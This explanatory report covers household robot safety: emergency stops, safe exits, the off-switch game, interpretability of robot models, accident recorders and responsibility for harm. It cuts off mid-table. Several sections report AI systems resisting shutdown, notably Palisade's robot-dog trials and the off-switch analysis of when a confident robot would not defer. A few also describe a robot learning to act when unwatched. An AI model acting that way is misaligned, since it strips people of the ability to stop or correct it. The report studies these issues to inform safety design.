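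OSHA's manual gives a maximum speed of 0.25 metres per second for a robot while a worker is teaching it from close by. A humanoid without brakes would crumple instead of toppling, which would probably soften the impact, but nobody could control where its weight landed. Prather and Keller note that a falling humanoid could trap a toddler.

To keep a humanoid from falling during an emergency stop, makers delay cutting power to its motors. Agility Robotics, a US company, gave an earlier version of its humanoid Digit a Category 1 emergency stop. The motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

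A robot in mid-stride may therefore have to keep moving in order to stop, by putting a foot down, bending its knees or swinging an arm to regain its balance. Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards forbid a stop from introducing new hazards, and that these extra movements could create some. If the child is standing behind the robot, a backward step that keeps the robot from falling could knock the child over.

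### Safe states for a balancing robot

A safe state is a condition the robot can enter and hold without causing harm. For a humanoid, standing still is a safe state only while the power and the balance software keep working. Sitting or kneeling is safer because the robot is lower and rests on a larger area, so losing power should matter much less.

Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier models of Agility's Digit robot had to work behind barriers, while the newest, Digit 5, uses sensors and AI to detect people nearby and stops or sits down if necessary. In a promotional video described in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026), the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. It can also step aside or stand still. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said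 the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects.

The video shows that the robot can kneel, but not how often it detects a person in time. Kneeling takes time, just as an arm needs distance to brake, so a child who runs in from the hall could reach the robot while it is still kneeling down. Digit 5 is also meant for factories and warehouses, and Agility doesn't plan to ship it until 2027. Agility's business chief, Daniel Diez, told the reporter that "the path to getting to the home is through industry".

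Another option is to accept that the robot may fall and control where it lands. Prather and Keller suggest, as an illustration, that when a person comes near, the robot could take a pose from which it would fall away from that person if it lost power. It could do this whenever someone enters a circle around it with a radius equal to its height, stretched in the direction it is moving. For the average humanoid, this circle covers about 8.3 square metres, which is most of a 12-square-metre kitchen, so the robot would spend nearly all its time there in this pose. With the child on one side and the parent on the other, it would also have no safe direction to fall.

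The reliability of these responses is hard to measure. Engineers usually rate a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour, and important safety functions on industrial robots must typically have fewer than one per million hours. Prather and Keller argue that this measure doesn't suit balance. Whether a robot can stop without falling depends on its posture, its load and the floor, so it may fall even when every part is working. They recommend measuring how often the robot succeeds in set tests, such as recovering from a push while carrying a load, though they admit that nobody can test every combination of conditions.

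The safety standards for such robots are unfinished. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was still a committee draft in June 2026. Agility proposed the standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For household robots, it refers makers to ISO 13482, whose revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was awaiting approval that month. Prather and Keller found little help in the existing version of ISO 13482, whose guidance is to minimise instability and consult stability tests for wheelchairs.

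### When someone withdraws permission

A robot on wheels can stop at a bad moment, such as when it is holding a tilted mug over a child. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that physical actions are not "atomic", a programmer's word for an operation that happens completely or not at all. A robot can stop halfway through an action, and this may be more dangerous than finishing it or never starting. Whoever approves an action should therefore also approve a safe way to end it partway through.

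Gill-Lakhowal writes about factories, but the argument applies equally well to a kitchen table. Suppose the parent says "stop" at one of these moments:

| Moment | Result of a bare halt | Possible planned exit |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper is empty | No harm | Hold still |
| The robot is carrying the full mug | Hot tea hangs where the child may reach it | Set the mug down at the back of the counter, then hold still |
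| The robot is carrying the knife | The blade stays in the air | Put the knife in the sink, then hold still |
| The gripper has closed on the child's sleeve | The robot keeps hold of the child | Open the gripper, then hold still |

Withdrawn permission also differs from a fault or a hazard. If the parent decides that the robot shouldn't touch the toy after all, the arm may be working properly and moving slowly, with nobody in its way. A safety filter would not intervene, so the robot needs a separate way to receive and act on the change. Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing this by withdrawing permission at random points in a job and checking whether the robot's behavior matches the approved exit. Makers should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit.

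The drawback of a planned exit is that the robot keeps moving after someone has told it to stop. If a parent tells it to stop because its cameras seem to have failed, it should not carry a knife across the room. A maker could offer two commands, one that ends the job by the planned exit and one that halts the robot at once and overrides everything else. But the parent would then have to choose the right one in a hurry.

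### The Cruise accident

A planned exit, such as pulling over, can do serious harm if the machine misjudges its situation. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour before it stopped again, according to the order in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits that month.

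Cruise explained the cause in a recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact. Cruise changed the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash.

Pulling over is a reasonable default, since a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. The mistake was pulling over without locating the pedestrian. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so road testing alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

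A home robot could make an injury worse by moving after a collision. Many cleaning robots return to their charging dock when something goes wrong, and a kitchen robot that did so after bumping into a child might drag the child by a sleeve caught in its wheel. After any contact with a person, a robot should probably stay still until its sensors or an operator can establish that moving is safe. This rule needs an exception for a robot that has stopped on someone's hand.

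### The off-switch game

A robot that chooses actions by predicting their results might also act to prevent a stop, even without a will to live. If its objective rewards clearing plates, being switched off scores poorly because the robot can't clear any without power.

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley analysed this problem in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot in their model tries to achieve what a person values but is unsure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing its plan and letting the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person presses the switch, that is evidence that the plan was bad, so an unsure robot has a reason not to disable the switch.

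Suppose the kitchen robot plans to put the toy away. This is worth +10 if the parent wants the toy gone and −20 if the child is still playing with it. The robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the parent wants it gone. The parent makes the right decision 80% of the time, and being off is worth 0. The expected values are

$$\text{act: } 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$$

$$\text{defer: } 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0.2 \times (-20) = 3.2$$

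Deferring is better than either acting or switching off. In the second line, the first term covers the good plans that the parent allows, and the second term covers the bad plans that the parent allows by mistake. Plans that the parent blocks add nothing.

The result changes as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act | Switch off | Defer to a parent who is right 80% of the time | Defer to a parent who is always right |
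|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2.0 | 0 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 89% | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 | 9.5 |

When the robot is more than about 89% confident that its plan is good, it does better by its own calculation if it acts without asking. At 95% confidence, the parent would wrongly block a good plan 19% of the time, losing 10 each time, and rightly block a bad one only 4% of the time, saving 20 each time. On average, the wrong blocks lose 1.9 and the right ones save 0.8. At this level of confidence, the robot would defer only if the parent were right more than about 90% of the time.

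A parent who is always right removes the problem. If *U* is the value of the plan to the parent, deferring is then worth the average of whichever is larger, *U* or 0, and this can never be less than the value of always acting or always switching off:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0)$$

### Objections to the game

The game assumes that the robot's objective is what the parent values, that its probabilities are sound, and that asking has no downside. Any of these assumptions can be false in a real kitchen.

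The robot's probability estimates are the most worrying part of the calculation. If the robot is 95% confident when it should be 60% confident, it acts and loses 2 on average, though deferring would have gained 3.2. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that a robot with a mistaken model of what people value may lose its reason to accept shutdown. People most need the switch when the robot's model is wrong. Justified confidence also weakens the incentive to defer, since a robot that has spent years learning a family's habits will often be more than 89% sure.

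Another objection is that a robot may avoid shutdown if it has information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen even when the person is perfectly rational. A robot whose camera shows that the child has lost interest in the toy may calculate that a parent in the next room would stop it for no good reason. The robot would sometimes be right, but the parent can't tell when from the next room, and a needless stop only leaves the table uncleared.

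The game also describes few existing robots. A VLA that imitates recorded movements doesn't calculate the value of deferring, and it isn't trained to promote the parent's welfare. The analysis is more useful as advice to designers, since it shows that a robot can have its own reason to accept correction. A maker shouldn't rely on that reason for an emergency stop, which has to work however confident the robot is.

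### Learning from being stopped

Stopping a robot that learns from experience can also change what it learns. If a parent stops the robot every time it reaches for a knife, it collects less reward on those occasions and may learn to fetch the knife when the parent is out of the room. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't change what it learns to do when nobody interrupts.

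Under suitable conditions, some common learning methods prevent interruptions from affecting what a robot learns. Q-learning estimates how good an action is by assuming that the robot will take the best available action next, so a forced halt doesn't lower the estimate. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually came next, including a forced halt, so it does learn from interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa corrects this. Their result covers only what the robot learns from interruptions and doesn't guarantee that its ordinary behaviour is safe.

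### Keeping the stop outside the model

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that unclear instructions explained similar results in an earlier Palisade experiment without a robot. A model told to finish a job, but not whether shutdown takes priority, may treat the shutdown as one more obstacle. When they rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. With the robot dog, explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common but did not end it in simulation, so unclear wording is probably only part of the explanation.

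To a parent trying to stop a robot, it hardly matters whether its model has misunderstood instructions or is pursuing a goal of its own, because either can keep the robot running. A stop mechanism should therefore not depend on the model it is meant to stop. Calling out "Stop!" does, since the robot's microphone has to pick up the word and its reasoning model has to interpret it correctly. The maker's power to disable a hosted model remotely doesn't rely on the model's judgement, but it needs a network link. A button wired to a separate safety controller, which cuts or limits power to the motors, works without the model or a network link.

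Factory robots already work like this, and humanoid makers are following. According to Automation World, Agility's Digit has a separate safety controller as well as an emergency stop button. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is adding equipment from FORT Robotics, including a hand-held device that lets a person stop a Digit 5 from a distance.

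A humanoid's stop can bypass the reasoning model and the VLA, but not the software that keeps the robot upright, because that software has to bring the robot safely to its knees. If the balance software has failed, a timer can cut the power after a second or two, and the robot will fall. The wheeled kitchen robot doesn't need software to stay upright, so its stop button can act directly on the motors and brakes. The gripper stays locked, though, and the parent still has to get the full mug of tea out of it.

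## Inspecting what a robot contains

If the parent stops the robot on its way to the bin, the toy is safe for the evening. The parent will still want to know why the robot picked it up and whether it will do the same tomorrow. To find out, somebody has to examine the robot's contents, which differ in who can read them and in how much they reveal. A typical arrangement for a home robot might look like this:

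| Contents | Who can usually read them | Who can change them | What they reveal about future behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The robot maker, or anyone if it is public | The robot maker, through updates | Fixed limits and stopping rules, often exactly |
| Weights | The model maker, or anyone if they are public | Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model | Very little until somebody runs the model |
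| Instructions | The maker; operators and users see some of them | Makers, operators and users | What people want from the robot, but not whether it will comply |
| Maps | The owner, through an app; the service company, if the robot uploads them | The robot, as it moves around; the owner | Where the robot can go and where it expects to find things |
| Memories | The same parties as for maps | The robot and anyone who talks to it | Habits and preferences that may affect the next job |
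| Logs | The service company and the maker; sometimes the owner | The robot, by adding to them; whoever controls the storage | What happened before |

Inspecting a robot's code gives the most certainty about what the robot will do. An engineer who reads in the code that the safety controller cuts the power above a certain speed knows that this will happen, as long as the hardware works. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine what every program will do, but makers can keep the important programs short enough to check.

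Reading a model's weights reveals almost nothing about how a robot will behave, even when all of them are available. The π0.7 model has about 4.9 billion weights, which would take 155 years to read at one per second, and someone who read them all still wouldn't know basic things such as what the robot does with toys. People learn more by running the model on test scenes.

Instructions are easy to read, but a robot might not follow them. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, told the π0.5 model not to do a task. It completed the task in 29 of 30 runs, compared with 26 of 30 when they told it to do the task.

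The parent's best chance of a quick answer is to check the robot's memories. A note such as "leftover objects go in the bin" would explain why the robot put the toy there, and the parent could delete the note. But some systems store memories as lists of numbers, which nobody can read directly. If the habit came from training, the memory would contain no such note. The log might then hold every camera image and motor command from that evening without showing why the robot chose the bin.

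### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), it would continuously record sensor readings, motor actions and relevant internal data, with the time and date, in a unit built to survive accidents. Storage is limited, so new records overwrite the oldest. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while some car recorders keep only 30 seconds. If the robot carried on working after the parent rescued the toy, a 30-second recorder would soon overwrite the evidence.

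*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that recording the steps of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. This is plausible for Winfield's consequence engine, which gives each possible action a score. The record might show that the engine scored a collision as harmless because its estimate of the person's speed was wrong. A VLA produces no such list of options and scores, so a recorder could save only the network's internal numbers, which someone would then have to interpret.

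A complete log is still useful because engineers can replay it. With the same inputs, weights and random numbers, they can rerun the decision and change one thing at a time. For example, they might edit the plates out of the picture and check whether the arm still takes the toy to the bin. This can identify what triggered the choice, even if nobody understands how the network arrived at it.

The engineering association IEEE has a standard for transparency in autonomous systems, IEEE 7001. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each level is a testable requirement. The standard doesn't set the level a given robot has to reach, and a robot may do well for one group and badly for another. For example, a maker could give investigators an excellent recorder but tell users nothing.

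*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a robot's data recorder. A shared format would help investigators who deal with robots from many makers.

Winfield's group has also tested the recorder in staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one that volunteers acted out, with one of them wearing a powered exoskeleton. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then compared their accounts with the black box data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. This tested the investigation procedure as well as the recorder, which is useful because the data and the testimony can each fill gaps in the other. The exercise can't show how often a recorder would explain a real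 accident, because the organisers chose what went wrong, and a real accident in a kitchen may have no witness old enough to interview.

### Logs that nobody can secretly change

After an accident, whoever controls the log may be tempted to edit it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function *H* turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different one. The robot computes each fingerprint $f_i$ from the new record $r_i$ and the previous fingerprint:

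$$f_i = H(r_i,\, f_{i-1})$$

If someone changes a recorded arm speed from 0.9 metres per second to 0.3, that record's fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. The robot can also sign each fingerprint with a secret key, which shows that the fingerprint came from that robot.

Anyone who has the signing key can rewrite the log and sign it again, so the robot also needs to send its latest fingerprint regularly to an outside party, such as an insurer. At 32 bytes a minute, this comes to about 46 kilobytes a day, and the insurer cannot reconstruct the kitchen from a fingerprint. If the log no longer matches the fingerprints the insurer holds, someone has altered it.

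A signed log can still be wrong. If the camera's lens was dirty, the signature proves only that nobody has changed the blurred picture since the robot recorded it.

### Probes and sparse features

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent. As a VLA processes an image and an instruction, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations.

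The simplest tool is a probe, a small formula that predicts a fact from the activations, such as whether the gripper is holding anything. If the probe works on new scenes, the activations contain that information, though the robot may not use it. Grant and colleagues' probes distinguished kinds of instruction with more than 99% accuracy in all five VLAs they studied, yet four of the five relied more on vision than on the instruction when the scene alone made the goal clear.

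To find out what else is in there, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. A single activation usually mixes several ideas, and a single idea is usually spread over many activations. The autoencoder rebuilds the whole list *x* as a sum of learned patterns, called features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i u_i$$

Here *b* is a fixed starting point, each *uᵢ* is a pattern, and *αᵢ* is how strongly it is present. Researchers train the autoencoder to rebuild *x* accurately while keeping almost every *αᵢ* at zero. They then look at when each feature is active and try to name it. For example, one feature might be active whenever the gripper is about to close.

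Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, examined a sample of 120 features from π0.5 and another VLA, OpenVLA. They linked 95 of them to a recognisable event or sight, such as grasping or carrying an object. But an automatic classifier labelled most of the full set of features as memorised, meaning they responded to a particular recording or scene. The memorised share ranged from 89% to more than 99% across models, and was lowest for the model trained on the most varied data.

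Those percentages depend on the method. The classifier for each dataset learned from only 30 features that people had labelled. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, also object that Swann and colleagues averaged the activations for each camera frame into one list. Averaging could lose a lot of information in Grant and colleagues' tests. When they replaced π0.5's activations with a rebuilt version, the model succeeded 81% of the time if they had processed each part separately and 3% if they had averaged the parts first. Ahmed and colleagues didn't average, and they found many features whose names still fitted on new runs.

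### Steering a robot from the inside

Researchers can test whether a feature affects behaviour by changing it while the robot works, which they call steering. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered a physical arm using groups of neurons that they had linked to particular words, and ran each version of the test ten times. Turning up the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin lower, but the "high" neurons made little difference. The "slow" neurons also worked better than the "fast" ones, although in that test the arm made only the unsteered movements, which the researchers compared with those the steered model would have commanded.

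Swann and colleagues got more specific effects in simulation. When they turned up a feature that was normally active just before a grasp, the arm hovered over the object without picking it up. When they turned up a feature for carrying, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination.

Steering can change which object a robot picks up. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), researchers asked a robot to put one object in a basket while they edited an average of 2.3 features, each a small group of numbers, to redirect it to another object. The robot went for the other object in all 60 trials and got it into the basket in 56. With ordinary sparse features, which are single numbers, it got the other object into the basket in 45 of 60 trials.

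Grant and colleagues replaced a large part of the activations in the movement network instead of editing a few features. They recorded π0.5's activations while a physical arm put a soft toy in a bowl, then inserted them when the arm was told to stack blocks. The arm reached for the toy in 18 of 26 trials. When they swapped the two tasks, it followed the inserted activations in all 26 trials. It did the wrong task in none of the 49 trials without insertion and in one of the 48 trials with random changes of the same size.

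They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials with the recorded activations inserted, the arm went to the old position and either closed on empty air or picked up the wrong block. This suggests that the activations represented a location rather than a particular object. Without the insertion, the arm went to the object's new position, so the robot normally uses its cameras to work out where to go.

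Steering, or editing a robot's internal activations, could give makers another means of control. For instance, they could strengthen the activations for "slow" when a child is near. Steering also creates a new way to tamper with a robot. Someone able to edit the activations could make it pick up a knife while the log still showed an instruction to pick up a mug, so a recorder would need to log such edits too.

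A feature's name can also be a poor guide to its effect. Ahmed and colleagues found that on OpenVLA, turning up a feature moved the arm as its name suggested for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. On π0.5, turning up a feature named for one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The feature was active before movements in that direction, but a maker who relied on its name to steer the arm would have got the opposite of the intended effect.

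### How much this explains

None of these studies reports what percentage of a robot's behaviour its features explain, but Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the features could explain failures. They built a monitor that raises an alarm when the features depart from their usual pattern. A language model then writes a short diagnosis based only on what the monitor recorded.

The alarms worked much better than the diagnoses. In simulation, the monitor caught 99% of π0.5's failures and raised false alarms in 3% of its successful runs. But the diagnosis gave the correct type for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and about a third of π0.5's. On a physical arm that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version of the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm, and the diagnosis was right in 3 of the 8 failures that the researchers could score. The main versions of the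 monitor were not clearly better than chance on the physical arm. The researchers think this is because an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left little of the failure to analyse.

Concepts also seem to be spread over several features. Grant and colleagues found that switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the cases they tried. So an inspector who switched off a feature for children and saw no change couldn't conclude that the robot ignores children.

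A method that works on one robot may also fail on another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, gave π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, altered instructions for 10,000 recorded moments. They then copied activations from a run with the original instruction into a run with the altered one, one layer at a time, to find where in the model the wording mattered. Both models reacted strongly when "left" became "right", but little when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. A shortcut that needs less computation than copying gave reliable results for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, warn that findings about language models don't transfer easily to VLAs, which have more kinds of input and output and often combine two types of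 network.

At present, a maker can use these tools to find and change particular things, such as how close the gripper is to closing, but can't use them to show that a robot has no dangerous habits.

### Written reasoning and the real cause

Some robot models write out their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not be what causes the action. Jindal and colleagues say that the traces from their trained models make safety reasoning "interpretable and transparent". A parent can read "The toy is rubbish, so I will put it in the bin", but the arm might have gone to the bin anyway because of a habit learned in training.

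In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves what the robot does, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how it actually chose. They compared two versions of a driving model, one of which had received extra training to follow better paths, on 200 samples. The extra training often improved the model's paths even when its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse, so the reasoning can't explain all of the improvement.

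Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by interfering with the reasoning text. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes forcing a robot's model to act after only some of its reasoning steps and comparing the result with its usual action. If the action hardly changes, the remaining steps had little influence. A faster version of the model, which let the robot move while it was still reasoning, generally scored lower on this measure, probably because its text lagged behind changes in the scene.

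*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports another test, in which the text itself was corrupted. The robot's success depended on which objects the reasoning named, but not on the order of the steps, words about position, or whether the text made sense. The text therefore seems to have influenced which object the robot went for. In the kitchen, an engineer could replace "The toy is rubbish" with "The child is playing with the toy". If the arm still went to the bin, the original sentence hadn't been the reason.

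A robot's reasoning can also fail to match what it does. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines this as a gap between the written plan and the physical outcome of the robot's movements. If the plan is to put a toy in its box but the toy lands in the bin, a camera can show the mismatch without anyone looking inside the network.

Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model to write reasoning consistent with the scene, its own earlier steps and the resulting action. The model became 1.6 times as responsive to rare, altered scenes as a leading existing model, which suggests that the training improved more than the wording. But they acknowledge that a model can write consistent reasoning and still choose its action without using that reasoning. A maker who rewards consistent explanations therefore has to keep testing whether changing an explanation changes the action.

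### Who gets to look

The people who want to inspect a robot rarely have everything they need. The model maker has the weights and the tools for reading activations, but the robot, its memory and perhaps the only log are in the owner's home. The owner can let an investigator in but may be unable to unlock the robot's storage. If the model runs on the maker's servers, an outside researcher can't insert activations or switch off features without the maker's help.

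Owners may not know what the robot sends out. In 2025, security researchers reported that a humanoid robot already on sale regularly sent data about its sensors and internal state to outside servers without notifying its users. An owner who monitors the home network may see that data is leaving, but if it is encrypted, they can't tell whether it contains battery readings or pictures of a child. Disconnecting the robot would stop the transfer, but it would also stop updates and remote help.

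Researchers have also paid less attention to this than to collisions and falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021. Most were about physical safety, and fewer were about cybersecurity or ethical and social questions.

Even data that people agreed to share can leak. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that workers hired to label images from test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had posted some of the images online, including one of a woman on a toilet. The maker, iRobot, said that the people who had the test robots had agreed to send it data. A visiting child can't give that consent and may not know that the robot has cameras.

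### Recording the robot without recording the family

The data that makes a recorder useful for investigating accidents can also make it useful for surveillance. Investigators trying to explain why a robot's arm hit a child would want the camera images from before the accident. But a recorder that keeps 25 hours of images will also capture family arguments, medicines on the counter and visitors. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* says that researchers still have to determine what the recorder should store, how often and for how long, and how to keep the data private.

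One compromise is to save descriptions, such as "child, 0.8 metres from the gripper", instead of images. This protects the family's privacy much better, but it fails when the robot's perception caused the accident. If the robot mistook the child for a chair, the description would list a chair, and nobody could discover the mistake from the record.

The recorder could instead keep encrypted images on the robot, overwrite them after a day, and require both the owner's key and an investigator's key to open them. This would stop the maker from looking through them out of curiosity. But owners could refuse to unlock evidence of their own carelessness, so someone would need the authority to overrule them. Laws that require logging may settle part of this.

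The maker has another reason to want the images, since recordings from real kitchens are valuable training data. Explaining an accident may require a few minutes of video from one robot, while training benefits from as much video as possible from all of them. A family could reasonably let the maker use its video to explain an accident but not for training.

### Whether deleted data is really gone

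Suppose the family did allow training and now wants its recordings deleted. The maker can erase the files and any backups, but the weights have already changed. In a simple form of training, each recording shifts the weights by a small amount:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t(\theta_{t-1})$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights, *η* is the step size, and *gₜ* is the direction of change computed from recording *t*. That direction depends on the weights at the time, which earlier recordings had already changed. If the maker subtracts the step that the family's recording caused, the recording's influence on every later step remains.

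Such traces can be quite specific. One memorised feature that Swann and colleagues found was most active when a robot grasped chess pieces in a particular office, and only weakly active for chessboards elsewhere. This doesn't mean that anyone could recover a picture of the office from the weights.

The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the deleted data. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers*, researchers found a feature that was active when a robot recovered from a failed grasp, and used it to find similar moments in a large set of recordings. They then retrained a model from an earlier version without letting it learn the movements from those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training material. When they forced the gripper shut before a grasp, the new model took much longer to reopen it. The paper reports an increase from 1.9 to 14.3 seconds in one place and from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds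 in another. The model still did its ordinary task in all 20 trials. However, retraining only slowed the recovery, and the camera images stayed in the training data. Each round of training also needed 32 high-end processors, so no maker would want to repeat it for every family that changes its mind about sharing its data.

A method that takes less computation is to divide the recordings among, say, ten separately trained networks and combine their outputs. Deleting one family's data then requires retraining only the network that used it. This works well when the outputs are labels, because the most common label can be chosen, but movements are harder to combine. If half the networks would pass the mug on the left and half on the right, the average path hits the mug. Other methods adjust the finished weights so that the model no longer seems to retain the data. In language models, researchers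 have found that a little further training can bring back material that seemed to have been removed.

A maker can avoid most of this by keeping what the robot learns about a household in a separate memory and never using it for training. The parent can then delete the memory without anyone having to retrain the model.

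## Law and responsibility when control is incomplete

Investigators with a good log may work out how a robot injured someone, but they still have to decide who should be held responsible. Suppose the kitchen robot has been learning at home for six months and now carries mugs along the edge of the table because this is faster than lifting them over the plates. The child reaches up and pulls at a mug, and hot tea scalds the child's arm. The model maker never trained the robot to use this route, the robot maker never tested it, the service company wasn't watching, and the parent only said "clear the table".

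The family of someone injured by a robot may want money for treatment, an explanation, someone to blame, or a change that prevents the next accident. People use the word "responsibility" for all of these, but one party may owe the money while only another can explain what happened.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be to blame for an accident like this. He starts from the principle that people deserve blame only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts, decide freely and have a real choice of actions.

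The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by supplying a manual that describes what the machine will do. Matthias suggests that even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down their own house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A machine that learns may do things that no manual describes. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that changes its walking style to save battery power. It learns to gallop and injures a small child while running around a flat. The manufacturer didn't choose the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. A machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors in use, so the manufacturer can't remove them all beforehand. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic,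 or face a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can justly be blamed.

The argument is strongest for robots that keep learning after sale, since a maker can at least test a fixed policy before shipping it. But Matthias requires too much foresight for responsibility. He dismisses failure statistics because they can't rule out a particular error, yet people often blame someone who took a risk without knowing exactly how it would turn out. A driver who speeds past a school can be blamed without knowing which child will step into the road. A maker that lets a robot invent new ways of moving around toddlers can likewise expect some of those movements to be dangerous. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer of learning lifts might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings.

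### Sparrow's three suspects

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who would be to blame if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed surrendering soldiers. In his example, the aircraft is working properly and has its own reasons for the attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners.

Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and they could neither control nor predict what the machine would choose after learning from experience. The commanding officer's position differs from that of a gunner who accepts that some shells will land off target, because the machine chooses its own targets. Blaming the machine makes sense only if people could punish it, so it would have to be able to suffer in a way that people could pity. Its destruction would then matter as much as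 a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to war.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but aren't mature enough to bear the blame. A just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong. Having a person approve every attack would help for a while, but he expects armies to drop this requirement because combat is getting faster and enemies can jam radio links.

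His conclusion doesn't apply to kitchen robots. Families already accept some accidents that are nobody's fault, such as a child falling off a chair, so the possibility of one isn't enough to make selling a home robot wrong. His comparison with child soldiers is more relevant, because the kitchen robot is less predictable than a tool and nobody could meaningfully punish it.

### Responsibility for the decision to deploy

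In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) draw the opposite lesson from child soldiers, arguing that the adults who arm children are plainly responsible for the killings that follow. Likewise, someone who hands a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is negligent, and the learner's limited skill doesn't excuse them. By this reasoning, whoever put a half-tested robot beside a toddler is responsible for that decision, even if nobody chose the mug's route.

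They do accept that a smaller gap in responsibility exists. Engineers build a bridge to a tolerance level, which is the degree of reliability that law or morality demands of it. If a 7-ton truck breaks a bridge with a 5-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If the bridge fails because its concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge, nobody is to blame. A robot could likewise injure someone even though everyone had done their job.

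The tolerance level therefore matters a great deal, and so does who bears the remaining risk. Simpson and Müller imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying. They compare four policies, two of them borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman:

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
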